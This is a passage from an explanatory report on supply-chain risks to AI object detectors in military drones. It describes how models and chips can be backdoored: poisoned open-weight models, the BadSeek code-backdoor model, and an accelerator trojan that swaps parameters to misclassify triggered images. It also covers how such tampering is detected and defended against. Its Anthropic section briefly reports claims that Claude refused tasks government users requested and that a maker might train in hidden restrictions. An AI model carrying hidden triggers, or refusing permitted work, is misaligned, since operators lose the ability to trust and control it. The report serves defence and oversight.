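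A deliberate backdoor is a possible but weak explanation. An increase of eight percentage points is small for a backdoor, since the edited and fine-tuned models described above usually misbehaved on most triggered inputs. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. Those words would be natural triggers of the kind described earlier, though created by training on political content. An evaluator could look for the same effect in a version of the model from before that training, and in requests that mention other disputed regions.

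Governments acted before these findings appeared. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and the next month Australia banned its products from government devices. Much of the concern was about user data reaching China through DeepSeek's app and website. That concern largely disappears when a developer runs a downloaded model on its own computers. *The Model You Downloaded*, citing CSIS, says such a model doesn't automatically send data to its creator. A later section covers the legal bans on military purchases.

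Running a model offline doesn't remove a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* demonstrates this with BadSeek, an open-source model that its creator trained to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. A backdoored detector could likewise fail to report a truck without connecting to the internet.

*The Model You Downloaded* states that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. It calls country of origin a weak way to screen models, because a domestic supplier can also deliver a poisoned one. This seems to describe the evidence correctly, but as with military models, the absence of a confirmed case is only modest reassurance. Origin still deserves some weight, because a government that can pressure a publisher has an easier way to poison its models than an outsider does.

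Buyers also risk losing their supply of models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Washington seemed certain to restrict trade with some Chinese technology companies, while Beijing was considering export limits that could cover open-weight models. A developer would keep any copy it had already downloaded but might lose later versions.

### What a buyer can do

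Training from scratch removes the inherited model, and it can be feasible for an object detector. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár found that a detector trained from scratch on about 10,000 varied images could match one that started from a pretrained model. With only 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch did far worse than the pretrained one. It also scored around five points lower on another set of about 15,000 images with fewer objects in each.

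The example detector has 20,000 images, so its developer might lose little accuracy or several points, and could run the experiment to find out. Training would also take much longer, which is awkward with a weekly deadline. The developer would still depend on outside libraries, labels and chips.

Most defence suppliers can't afford to train a large language model from scratch, and doing so wouldn't rule out backdoors, because the training text comes largely from the internet. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf and colleagues, 2026) examines poisoning through internet text. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (Miyazono) cites evidence that Russian-operated websites already produce propaganda specifically to influence AI training data.

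A vetted base is a pretrained model that a trusted team has checked and approved. The team can get the model from its original publisher, record its hash, convert it to a format that holds only numbers, then fine-tune trial copies and test them. Vetting takes staff time for every new version, so developers would often use an older and less accurate model. Sharing the work across an army greatly reduces the work for each company. Few of the companies that use Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom, for instance, would have the resources to repeat the checks on their own. But if the approved model had a backdoor that the checks missed, every company using the model would inherit it, so an army should approve at least two bases from unrelated publishers.

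A buyer can also accept that the model might be tampered with and limit the damage. For a language model that operates a computer, Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and sensitive files out of its reach, logging what it does and requiring a person to approve important actions. These measures can prevent theft and sabotage, but the approvals slow the work and the restrictions make the agent less useful.

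Isolation does less for a detector, because the harm comes from its ordinary output. The developer would need a second detector built on an unrelated base. Suppose each detector normally finds 70% of vehicles, and a backdoor in one of them hides 90% of the trucks that carry a certain marking. Used alone, the backdoored detector would find only 10% of those trucks. If the detectors' errors were independent, the pair would find

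1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 73%

The real figure would be lower, since poor light and netting affect both detectors. Using both would also cause more false alarms and require about twice the computing power, which a cheap guidance module may not have. Running the second detector on the ground, on recorded video, would avoid the extra load on the drone but would find the missed truck later.

For the example detector, a vetted base with a second detector on the ground is probably the best value, and it also makes the first base easier to abandon. *The Model You Downloaded* recommends that companies measure how long it takes to replace a model under stress. The developer could rehearse the replacement by fine-tuning the second detector's base on the full dataset every few weeks, so that crews have a usable detector if the first one comes under suspicion.

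## Tampered chips and firmware in drones

A clean model can produce wrong results on a tampered chip. Even if the example detector's developer vets the pretrained model, checks every weekly batch and confirms that each drone carries the right file, an adversary could still alter the result while the drone calculates it.

### What runs a model on a drone

Several pieces of electronics affect what the crew sees, though a single chip often combines the main processor and the AI accelerator.

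| Part | Its job | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera module | Turns light or heat into a digital image | Alter the image before the model receives it |
| Main processor | Runs the software and turns the model's results into boxes | Delete a box or change a class name |
| AI accelerator | Does the model's multiplications quickly | Calculate with the wrong parameters |
| Memory | Stores the model file and holds the parameters in use | Supply altered parameters |
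| Flight controller | Steers the drone | Crash or divert it, without affecting detection |
| Radio | Carries video and commands | Block or alter video, or let an outsider in |

Nearly all of these parts contain firmware. When the drone starts, the processor copies the model's parameters from storage into working memory. For each frame, it sends them to the accelerator in portions because the accelerator can't hold them all at once.

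Let θ be the parameters in the model file and x the image the camera should deliver. The developer expects the result f(x, θ). On tampered electronics, the crew may instead get

g(f(h(x), θ + δ))

where h is a change to the image in the camera, δ is a change to the parameters on their way into the calculation, and g is a change to the finished result. Checking the file's hash confirms only θ.

### Triggers, effects and points of entry

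A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It has an effect and a trigger, which may be a date, a radio command or a rare sequence of data. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, who study how to detect trojans, give a kill switch and leaked information as examples of effects. A trojan can also change a calculation, so it could act like a backdoor in a model. A kill switch is simpler, because the adversary doesn't need to know which model the chip will run.

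| Stage | Who has access | What could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip designer's staff, or suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and design software | Almost any trojan, in every chip of that type |
| Fabrication | The factory, or someone who alters the design files on their way there | Small circuit changes, such as replaced logic gates |
| Assembly | The board maker, a distributor or the drone workshop | A swapped or extra chip, or altered firmware |
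| Update | Whoever controls the update channel | Altered firmware, but no change to fixed circuits |

Firmware is far easier to change than silicon because it sits in rewritable memory, so an adversary can alter it long after manufacture and without a chip factory. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen makers, which let the group's malware survive when the disk was reformatted. In July 2025 the Russian developers of modified firmware for Chinese DJI drones said that someone had broken into the servers that distribute it.

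Firmware is also easier to check and repair than a chip. A developer can often read it out, compare its hash with the maker's version and load a clean copy. Reading it out with separate equipment is safer, since tampered firmware could return a clean copy to the drone's own software. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a trojan in finished silicon stays there for the life of the chip.

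Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), a common type of chip, blur this distinction because their owners can rearrange the circuits by loading a configuration file. An adversary with access to that file could add a trojan after the chip has left the factory.

### A trojan in a commercial AI accelerator

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, assumed that the adversary knows all the parameters of a finished network and tampers with a chip built for it. Drone developers more often buy a general-purpose accelerator designed before their model existed.

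Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, got around this with a trojan that the adversary programs later. They added circuitry to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running on an FPGA. The circuitry could replace chosen parameters as they arrived, but did nothing until someone loaded the replacement values. The researchers then calculated which parameters to replace so that a traffic-sign model would classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a pattern covered 6.25% of the picture.

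Replacing 30 parameters made the attack work 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as for the untampered model on that chip. The trojan increased the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24% and added no delay. Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 parameters as 0.069% of the model, but that percentage implies a total of about 43,500 parameters, roughly the size of the network's last layer, so the share of the whole network is much smaller.

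The replacements also kept a high success rate after the researchers lightly fine-tuned the model on about 4,400 more images, so a weekly update might not stop the attack. Restarting from the pretrained model each week would probably change the parameters more and could make old replacement values useless.

The adversary has to alter the accelerator before manufacture, copy the model from a fielded device and then load the replacement values into other devices. The adversary could copy the model from a captured drone if the drone's encryption fails, but loading the values into drones that Ukrainian units still hold is harder. The researchers loaded the values by updating the FPGA, whereas a chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden way to receive them.

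An adversary who seized the update channel could tamper with the model or firmware directly. The main advantage of using the trojan instead would be that checks of the model file would find nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trojan can plant a backdoor, but only weakly supports the idea that anyone would choose this route against a cheap drone. It also used a model that names one sign per picture, not a detector.

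### What a microscope can find

Inspectors can look for trojans by removing a chip's layers, photographing the circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design files. In their 2023 study *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team introduced small mismatches between chips and designs, and another searched for them without knowing where they were.

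The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, according to CASA, the Ruhr University Bochum research group behind the study. All About Circuits reported that the method also raised about 500 false alarms. All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip, and it was unclear whether better pictures would have revealed them.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the pictures and found that better images of the same kind often wouldn't help. Engineers build chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, and some cells with opposite functions have the same visible pattern. The 28-nanometre chip's set of cells had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre sets had one each. Their improved method detected every change in the original test, but it couldn't distinguish between the cells in each pair.

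In one demonstration, researchers swapped two cells in the 28-nanometre design of a small processor. In simulation, the change gave every program full control of the processor. They didn't manufacture the chip, but pictures of the same cells suggested that an inspector would see nothing wrong.

More sensitive imaging can separate some lookalike cells, but good pictures of a chip's contact layer cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). Inspectors can instead measure side channels such as power use, which typically reveal trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the chip design. The trojan in the Xilinx accelerator was about one four-hundredth of that accelerator's size, so it might be large enough to find. But the inspector would need a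 clean chip for comparison, and none exists if the designer put the trojan in every copy.

Chip designers can deal with lookalike cells more cheaply by leaving them out of security-critical designs. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 designers tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even their highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

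### Actel, Supermicro and Nvidia

The best-documented dispute over a military chip concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA from Actel, an American company that Microsemi had bought. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported a hidden way to access the chip's configuration through its testing interface. They extracted the key that unlocked this access and said the backdoor was in the silicon, not in any firmware.

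An early draft had leaked that May and led to reports of a Chinese backdoor. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quoted the researchers as saying that the manufacturer had inserted the backdoor and that the chip was made in China. Skorobogatov later wrote on the University of Cambridge's *Research project* page that the researchers had never accused China of inserting it. Microsemi denied that the chip had any feature designed to bypass users' security, and said it disabled the internal test facility in every chip it shipped.

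The undocumented access seems more likely to be a leftover factory test function than sabotage, because chip makers need such access to find faults. But if the extracted key works as the researchers describe, an enemy could exploit the access whatever its original purpose. The case shows that undocumented access can exist in a military-grade chip, but not that a foreign government planted it.

The Supermicro allegation has much weaker support. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to the American company's server circuit boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further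 claims in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced a tampered board.

China has made similar accusations against an American company. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* quotes the regulator as saying that Nvidia's chips had "serious security issues". Nvidia denied having any backdoor that would allow remote access or control, and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that chips should not have kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence. The US government had only recently allowed H20 sales to China again, so both sides had commercial and political reasons for what they said.

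### Where drone parts come from

Ukraine bought nearly 90% of its imported drone parts directly from China at the beginning of 2024, but only 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data in Kullab (2026), *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*. The share made in China probably fell less, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made there.

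Thermal cameras are especially hard to replace. Ukrainian companies design their own but import the heat sensors and lenses. A manufacturer told Kullab that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. Another executive said that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (August 2026) reported that Ukraine had secured a European Union exemption to buy Chinese components.

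Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, partly because of Western sanctions, but it has less reason to fear that Beijing will favour its enemy. The Ukrainian manufacturers mainly fear losing their supplies, which is a different risk from tampering. A Chinese factory that built the same trojan into every sensor would also endanger its Russian customers. To harm only Ukraine, a supplier would need to know which parts were going there, or plant something dormant and activate it selectively later, and firmware would suit this better than silicon.

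The United States has restricted foreign parts across its drone market, including in civilian drones. Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them there. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of security risks, so new models can't get that authorization. The reasons in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) include spying, data theft and the risk that someone could disable drones through software updates.

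The FCC's definition of critical components includes flight controllers, communications and navigation systems, sensors and any associated software. It doesn't name AI chips, although the FCC says the list is incomplete.

According to TV Technology's *FCC Removes More Drones from Covered List of Banned Products*, the ban has three main exemptions: equipment on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of cleared drones, products that count as domestic under the Buy American standard, and products with individual approval. Edwards (2026), in *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban*, reported that the FCC had extended two exemptions to January 2028.

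Drone models that already had authorization stayed on sale (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026). In July 2026 the FCC proposed ending imports and marketing of already authorized equipment from nine companies, though people could still fly what they owned (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026).

These rules reduce the number of foreign suppliers with access to American drones, but they restrict parts mainly by country of manufacture. They don't require anyone to look inside a chip, and a trojan can enter through a design file or an employee in any country.

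### Checking the example detector's chip

The developer doesn't have the design files for the commercial chip it buys, so it can't make the comparison that Puschner and colleagues used. It can still use four other checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful sourcing | Counterfeit or swapped chips | Tampering by the chip maker or its factory |
| Signed boot | Firmware that someone changed after the maker signed it | Malicious firmware with a valid signature, and trojans in silicon |
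| Comparing outputs with a reference device | Wrong parameters or results on the test images | A trojan that stays inactive during the test |
| Destructive sampling | Visible circuit changes in the chips examined | Lookalike cells, and tampered chips outside the sample |

Careful sourcing means buying from the maker or its authorised distributors and recording each chip's batch number. Buying through an intermediary may hide that the customer is an army, but it also creates another opportunity to swap parts. The intermediary might even be a front company, like the one behind Hezbollah's exploding pagers.

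A chip with signed boot stores a key, or the key's fingerprint, in memory that nobody can rewrite. At power-on, the chip checks the firmware's digital signature before running it, and each layer of software then checks the next, up to the model file. The camera and radio have their own firmware, which the main chip may never check. An FPGA's configuration file also needs protection, which Warnecke and colleagues warn is hard to get right.

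The developer runs the same images through the drone's chip and through an exact software copy of the compressed model on an ordinary computer, then compares the outputs. A second chip of the same type is a poor reference because it may contain the same trojan. Testing 2,000 images at ten a second takes less than four minutes per drone.

The comparison between the accelerator and its software copy should include the raw scores behind each box as well as the class names. The trojan in *Evil from Within* replaced parameters whenever the target model ran, even on pictures without the trigger. This rarely changed the answer on those pictures, but it could still have shifted the scores. Many accelerators calculate in whole numbers, so a faithful software copy should produce identical scores, and an unexplained difference would justify an investigation. Harmless differences in rounding could cause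 false alarms until the developer makes both versions round the same way.

This test won't identify the trigger. It will also find nothing if the adversary hasn't yet loaded the replacement values, so the developer should repeat it on drones that come back from the front. Warnecke and colleagues also suggest changing the order in which the drone sends parameters to the accelerator. This could stop their trojan from finding the parameters it has to replace, but it wouldn't reveal the trojan.

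The developer could destructively sample chips from different batches and distributors, photographing them and comparing the images. This might expose a tampered batch, but not a trojan that the maker put in every chip. If 5% of a batch of 1,000 chips were tampered with, a sample of ten would miss all the bad ones about 60% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a sample of nearly 60. The microscope work is expensive even though the chips are cheap, and many AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres. An army could do this once for a chip that many of its suppliers use, but a small drone company probably shouldn't try.

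The developer's time is better spent on firmware checks and output comparisons, which cost little and cover the easier attacks. Neither will reveal a dormant kill switch in the chip itself. The developer could limit the damage from such a switch by putting a chip from an unrelated maker in perhaps a third of the drones. Every weekly update would then need converting and testing for both chips, but a single hidden command couldn't ground the whole fleet.

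## Provenance records and procurement rules

Many of the defences described so far work only if the developer knows where its data and models came from. It can't cap a unit's share of the weekly batch without knowing which unit sent each image, or check a download without knowing which official release to compare it with. Provenance records hold this information.

### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

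A useful provenance record states where and when an item originated, which sensor or tool produced it, who handled it and what changes they made. It also needs a hash and a signature, which make later tampering detectable.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Hashes are therefore a good defence against substitution. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, puts the cost of buying enough expired web domains to poison some public image collections at as little as $60. If the collection's publisher lists a hash for every image, a developer can discard any image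 that has changed.

A hash doesn't help if an intruder can edit both the file and the stored hash. To detect tampering in that case, the developer needs digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

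The NSA and its partners advise whoever changes a dataset to sign the new version, using signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge. They also recommend a ledger that people can add to but not edit. One way to build it is to give each entry a hash that depends on the entry before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

where H is the hash function. Changing entry 50 changes h₅₀ and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the army that buys the detector.

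Ordinary processing also changes a file's hash. Cutting a frame from a video or resizing that frame produces a new file, which needs its own entry pointing back to the original. The signatures need little storage. With ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant standards, signatures for the example detector's 104,000 images a year would take roughly 350 megabytes. Getting tired drone crews and hurried annotators to keep the records is harder than storing them.

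### A sample record and a bill of materials

The entries below are invented, and the hashes show only their first four characters.

| | Frontline image | Its label | Pretrained model | Training library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Drone 17, sighting 2204 | Annotators 6 and 14 | Publisher's official page | Official package index |
| Time | 14 March, 09:42 | 16 March, 13:05 | Downloaded 3 January | Installed 3 January |
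| Sensor or tool | Colour camera, firmware 2.1 | Labeling tool 5.0 | Publisher names one public photo collection | Version 8.3 |
| Handlers | Unit 4, upload server | Contractor, reviewer 2 | Vetting team | Build server |
| Changes | Cut from video, resized | Reviewer changed "car" to "truck" | Converted to a numbers-only format | None |
| Hash | 9f3a… | 41c7… | e05b… | 77d2… |
| Signature | Drone's key, valid | Reviewer's key, valid | None from publisher | Maintainer's key, valid |

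The missing signature is worth recording because it means the download page is the developer's only evidence of where the model came from.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials adds the models, the datasets and the way the developer trained them. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for such lists, can describe all of these. For the version of the example detector released in week 11, the list would include:

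- the hash of the pretrained model
- the hash of a list of all 42,000 training images and their labels
- the training code, its settings and the random starting point
- the version of every software library
- the tool that compressed the model, and the chip and firmware it runs on

If a developer records which library releases went into each version of a detector, it can identify the affected versions when someone discovers a malicious release, as happened with Ultralytics in 2024. Without that record, the developer would have to suspect every version.

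A bill of materials can include only what suppliers disclose, and few publishers of pretrained models list every training image. The NSA and its partners suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. This certification provides less assurance than it seems to, because a supplier can sign it honestly without having checked the data.

### A genuine image of a staged scene

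Suppose drone 17 films the staged truck described earlier, with the white diamond on its roof, and signs the image. The hash matches, the signature is valid, and both annotators correctly label it "truck". The image is still poisoned, even though every entry in its provenance record is true.

The signature proves that drone 17's key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was genuine. The NSA guidance likewise notes that content credentials, a standard way of attaching signed origin information to media, do not establish whether the content is "true".

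Some details in a signed provenance record may be false. A drone may sign the position that its navigation system reports, and an adversary can feed that system a false one. Someone who points a trusted camera at a screen gets a validly signed picture of whatever the screen shows. A bribed annotator can also validly sign a false label, though the signature identifies whom to question.

Text has the same problem. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an adversary can make false edits just before a snapshot is taken, leaving volunteers too little time to remove them. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The poisoned snapshot would still match Wikipedia's own hash, because the hash is computed after the false edits are made.

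Records still help to find staged scenes, because the comparison of sites, dates and sensors described earlier depends on them.

### Keeping records in a war

If a drone signs a whole video at once, losing any part of it over the radio link makes the signature useless. If it signs each second separately, a gap invalidates only that second's signature. Analog video carries no signature, so the ground station has to sign what it receives, which protects the footage only from that point on. The crew can compare the received video with the signed copy on board if the drone returns, but many do not.

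A captured drone may still hold a working signing key. When unit 4 loses drone 17 at 10:00, it has to report the loss, and the developer has to stop trusting the drone's key. The timestamps in the drone's images are unreliable because whoever has the drone can set its clock back. The server should therefore record when each file arrives and quarantine every file signed with that key that arrived after 10:00, even if the file is dated earlier.

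The NSA and its partners treat missing metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file, as a security risk in itself, and recommend checking metadata before training and filling gaps from trusted sources. Rejecting every file without a usable record could hurt forces at the front. If 300 of a week's 2,000 images have no such record, rejecting them removes 15% of the batch, and possibly the only pictures of a new launcher. The developer could admit those that a person has confirmed from another source, mark them in the record and keep them out of the trusted test set. It could also train a second version of the model without them and compare the two.

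Civilian footage will often fall into this group. Messaging apps commonly recompress videos and strip out the time and place, so the hash no longer matches the original. A person filming in occupied territory also has good reason to stay anonymous, because a record that identified them could get them killed.

Allies face a milder version of the same conflict. A full record shows where a unit was, when, and with which drone, and Ukraine removes such details before it shares data. A partner could receive a sealed version instead:

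c = H(full record followed by r)

Ukraine would keep the record and a long random number r, and hand over only c. If an image later came under suspicion, Ukraine could reveal the record and r, and the partner could confirm that nobody had rewritten the record. Without r, the partner could test guesses against c until one matched, because times and places are easy to guess. Until Ukraine reveals the record, though, the partner has to trust that it is accurate.

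### What is required and what is only advised

The NSA guidance is advice. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA "encouraged" defence companies and the owners of national security systems to review it.

The guidance's sections on hashes and signatures are still sound, but two other recommendations look weaker now. One is to add clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, which the 250-document study later called into question. The other is to suspect an attack when performance changes abruptly and ordinary drift when it changes slowly. A backdoor may cause neither kind of change, and a new type of camouflage can cause an abrupt drop without any tampering.

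The US is introducing binding rules slowly, through its annual defence authorization acts. Section 1512 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for its AI systems that addresses data poisoning and counterfeit parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists a policy deadline of 180 days after passage, which fell in mid-June 2026, and a deadline of 31 August for a report on threats and protective measures.

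Section 1513 is the part that will affect suppliers. It directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, then add it to its purchasing rules and to the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that contractors can't be required to follow the framework until it exists. The Pentagon must also weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), so the maker of a $50 guidance module may face lighter requirements than the maker of a large targeting system. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a separate framework for assessing AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, which is due by June 2027.

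Section 1532 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and generally bars contractors from using such AI in defence work. Complying requires a decent bill of materials, because someone can fine-tune a DeepSeek model and publish it under another name.

Two further measures are still proposals. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft of the fiscal 2027 act includes a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the Senate, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' parameters and training,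 along with any sabotage of data or models. They would also have to recertify this information at least every 90 days, and report national security incidents, such as stolen parameters, within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days. The threshold would exclude most small drone companies, including one like the developer of the example detector.

Allied rules leave similar gaps. The British, Australian and New Zealand agencies that co-wrote the NSA guidance also offer it as advice. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its teams to follow its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many digital products to keep a software bill of materials, but exempts products developed exclusively for defence.

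An army that wants provenance records now should therefore require them in its contracts. It could demand signed labels, a hash for every model, and a list of subcontractors and where their staff work. The Pentagon failed to get such a list from Microsoft.

### The Anthropic designation

The US government can also exclude a supplier altogether. Two laws let it declare a company a supply chain risk, and Lawfare counted only one publicly reported use of either before 2026. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In early 2026 the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, an American company.

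The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a risk.

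Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model was a "black box" that might contain backdoors. He also objected to the two restrictions, to Anthropic's comments in the press and to its leaders' questions about Claude's use in an active operation.

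Anthropic reasoned that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale existing law did not anticipate. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

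The government then dropped its argument about live interference and said the danger was "model poisoning" in a future version. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage and had punished the company for criticising it.

That ruling concerned section 3252, one of the two laws. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a separate exclusion under the other law, section 4713. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably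 feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not on the company's opinions.

The wording of the laws partly explains the different outcomes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The courts also read the facts differently. The California court traced one set of refusals to a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and wrote that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

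Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, writing that section 4713 does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). CCIA, an industry association, objected that the decision widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

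Neither ruling identifies any tampering with Claude. Evidence of tampering could include a file that doesn't match its published hash, an unexplained change to the training data, or behaviour that appears only with a trigger. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The dispute was over terms of use, and someone deciding whether to trust a model should check the reasons for a designation before treating it as a warning about backdoors.

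The Pentagon's worry about reliability is still fair. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a model will refuse a task, and a supplier that can train in an announced restriction could also train in a hidden one. But every supplier of a large model has that ability. Provenance records wouldn't rule out a hidden restriction, because a model poisoned by its own maker would still have a valid signature. A buyer can protect itself by continuing to use a version it has tested, recording that version's hash, and testing each replacement before switching.

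The designation also showed why the Pentagon needs bills of materials. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, which they could do only if they knew where those products were. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, cite reports that the military has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. A bill of materials would therefore have to list the models used to write a product's code separately from the models built into it.

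## Searching data and models for hidden backdoors

A model with a complete and accurate provenance record can still contain a backdoor, so a developer also has to examine the images and the model. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that most detection methods assume the defender has things that the buyer of a finished model lacks. The table shows what the main searches need. "Weights" are the parameters that multiply a network's inputs.

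| Search | Training data | Trusted clean images | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding outliers in the data | Needed | Usually a small set | Not needed |
| Grouping internal activations | Needed | Not needed | Full |
| Reconstructing a trigger | Not needed | A small set | Usually full, though some methods only run the model |
| Inspecting weights | Not needed | Not needed | Full, often with other models for comparison |

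The example detector's developer can try all of these methods on its own weekly versions. On the pretrained model it downloads, it can use only trigger reconstruction and weight inspection, because it doesn't have the publisher's training images.

### Outliers in the images

AutoDetect, the tool that TNO built alongside its attack experiment, looks for parts of an image that don't resemble ordinary photographs. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then redraws the image from them. Liezenga and colleagues trained theirs on a large public collection of everyday photos, so it redraws familiar textures well and a garish printed patch badly. The tool works in four steps:

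1. It redraws the image and measures the error at each pixel.
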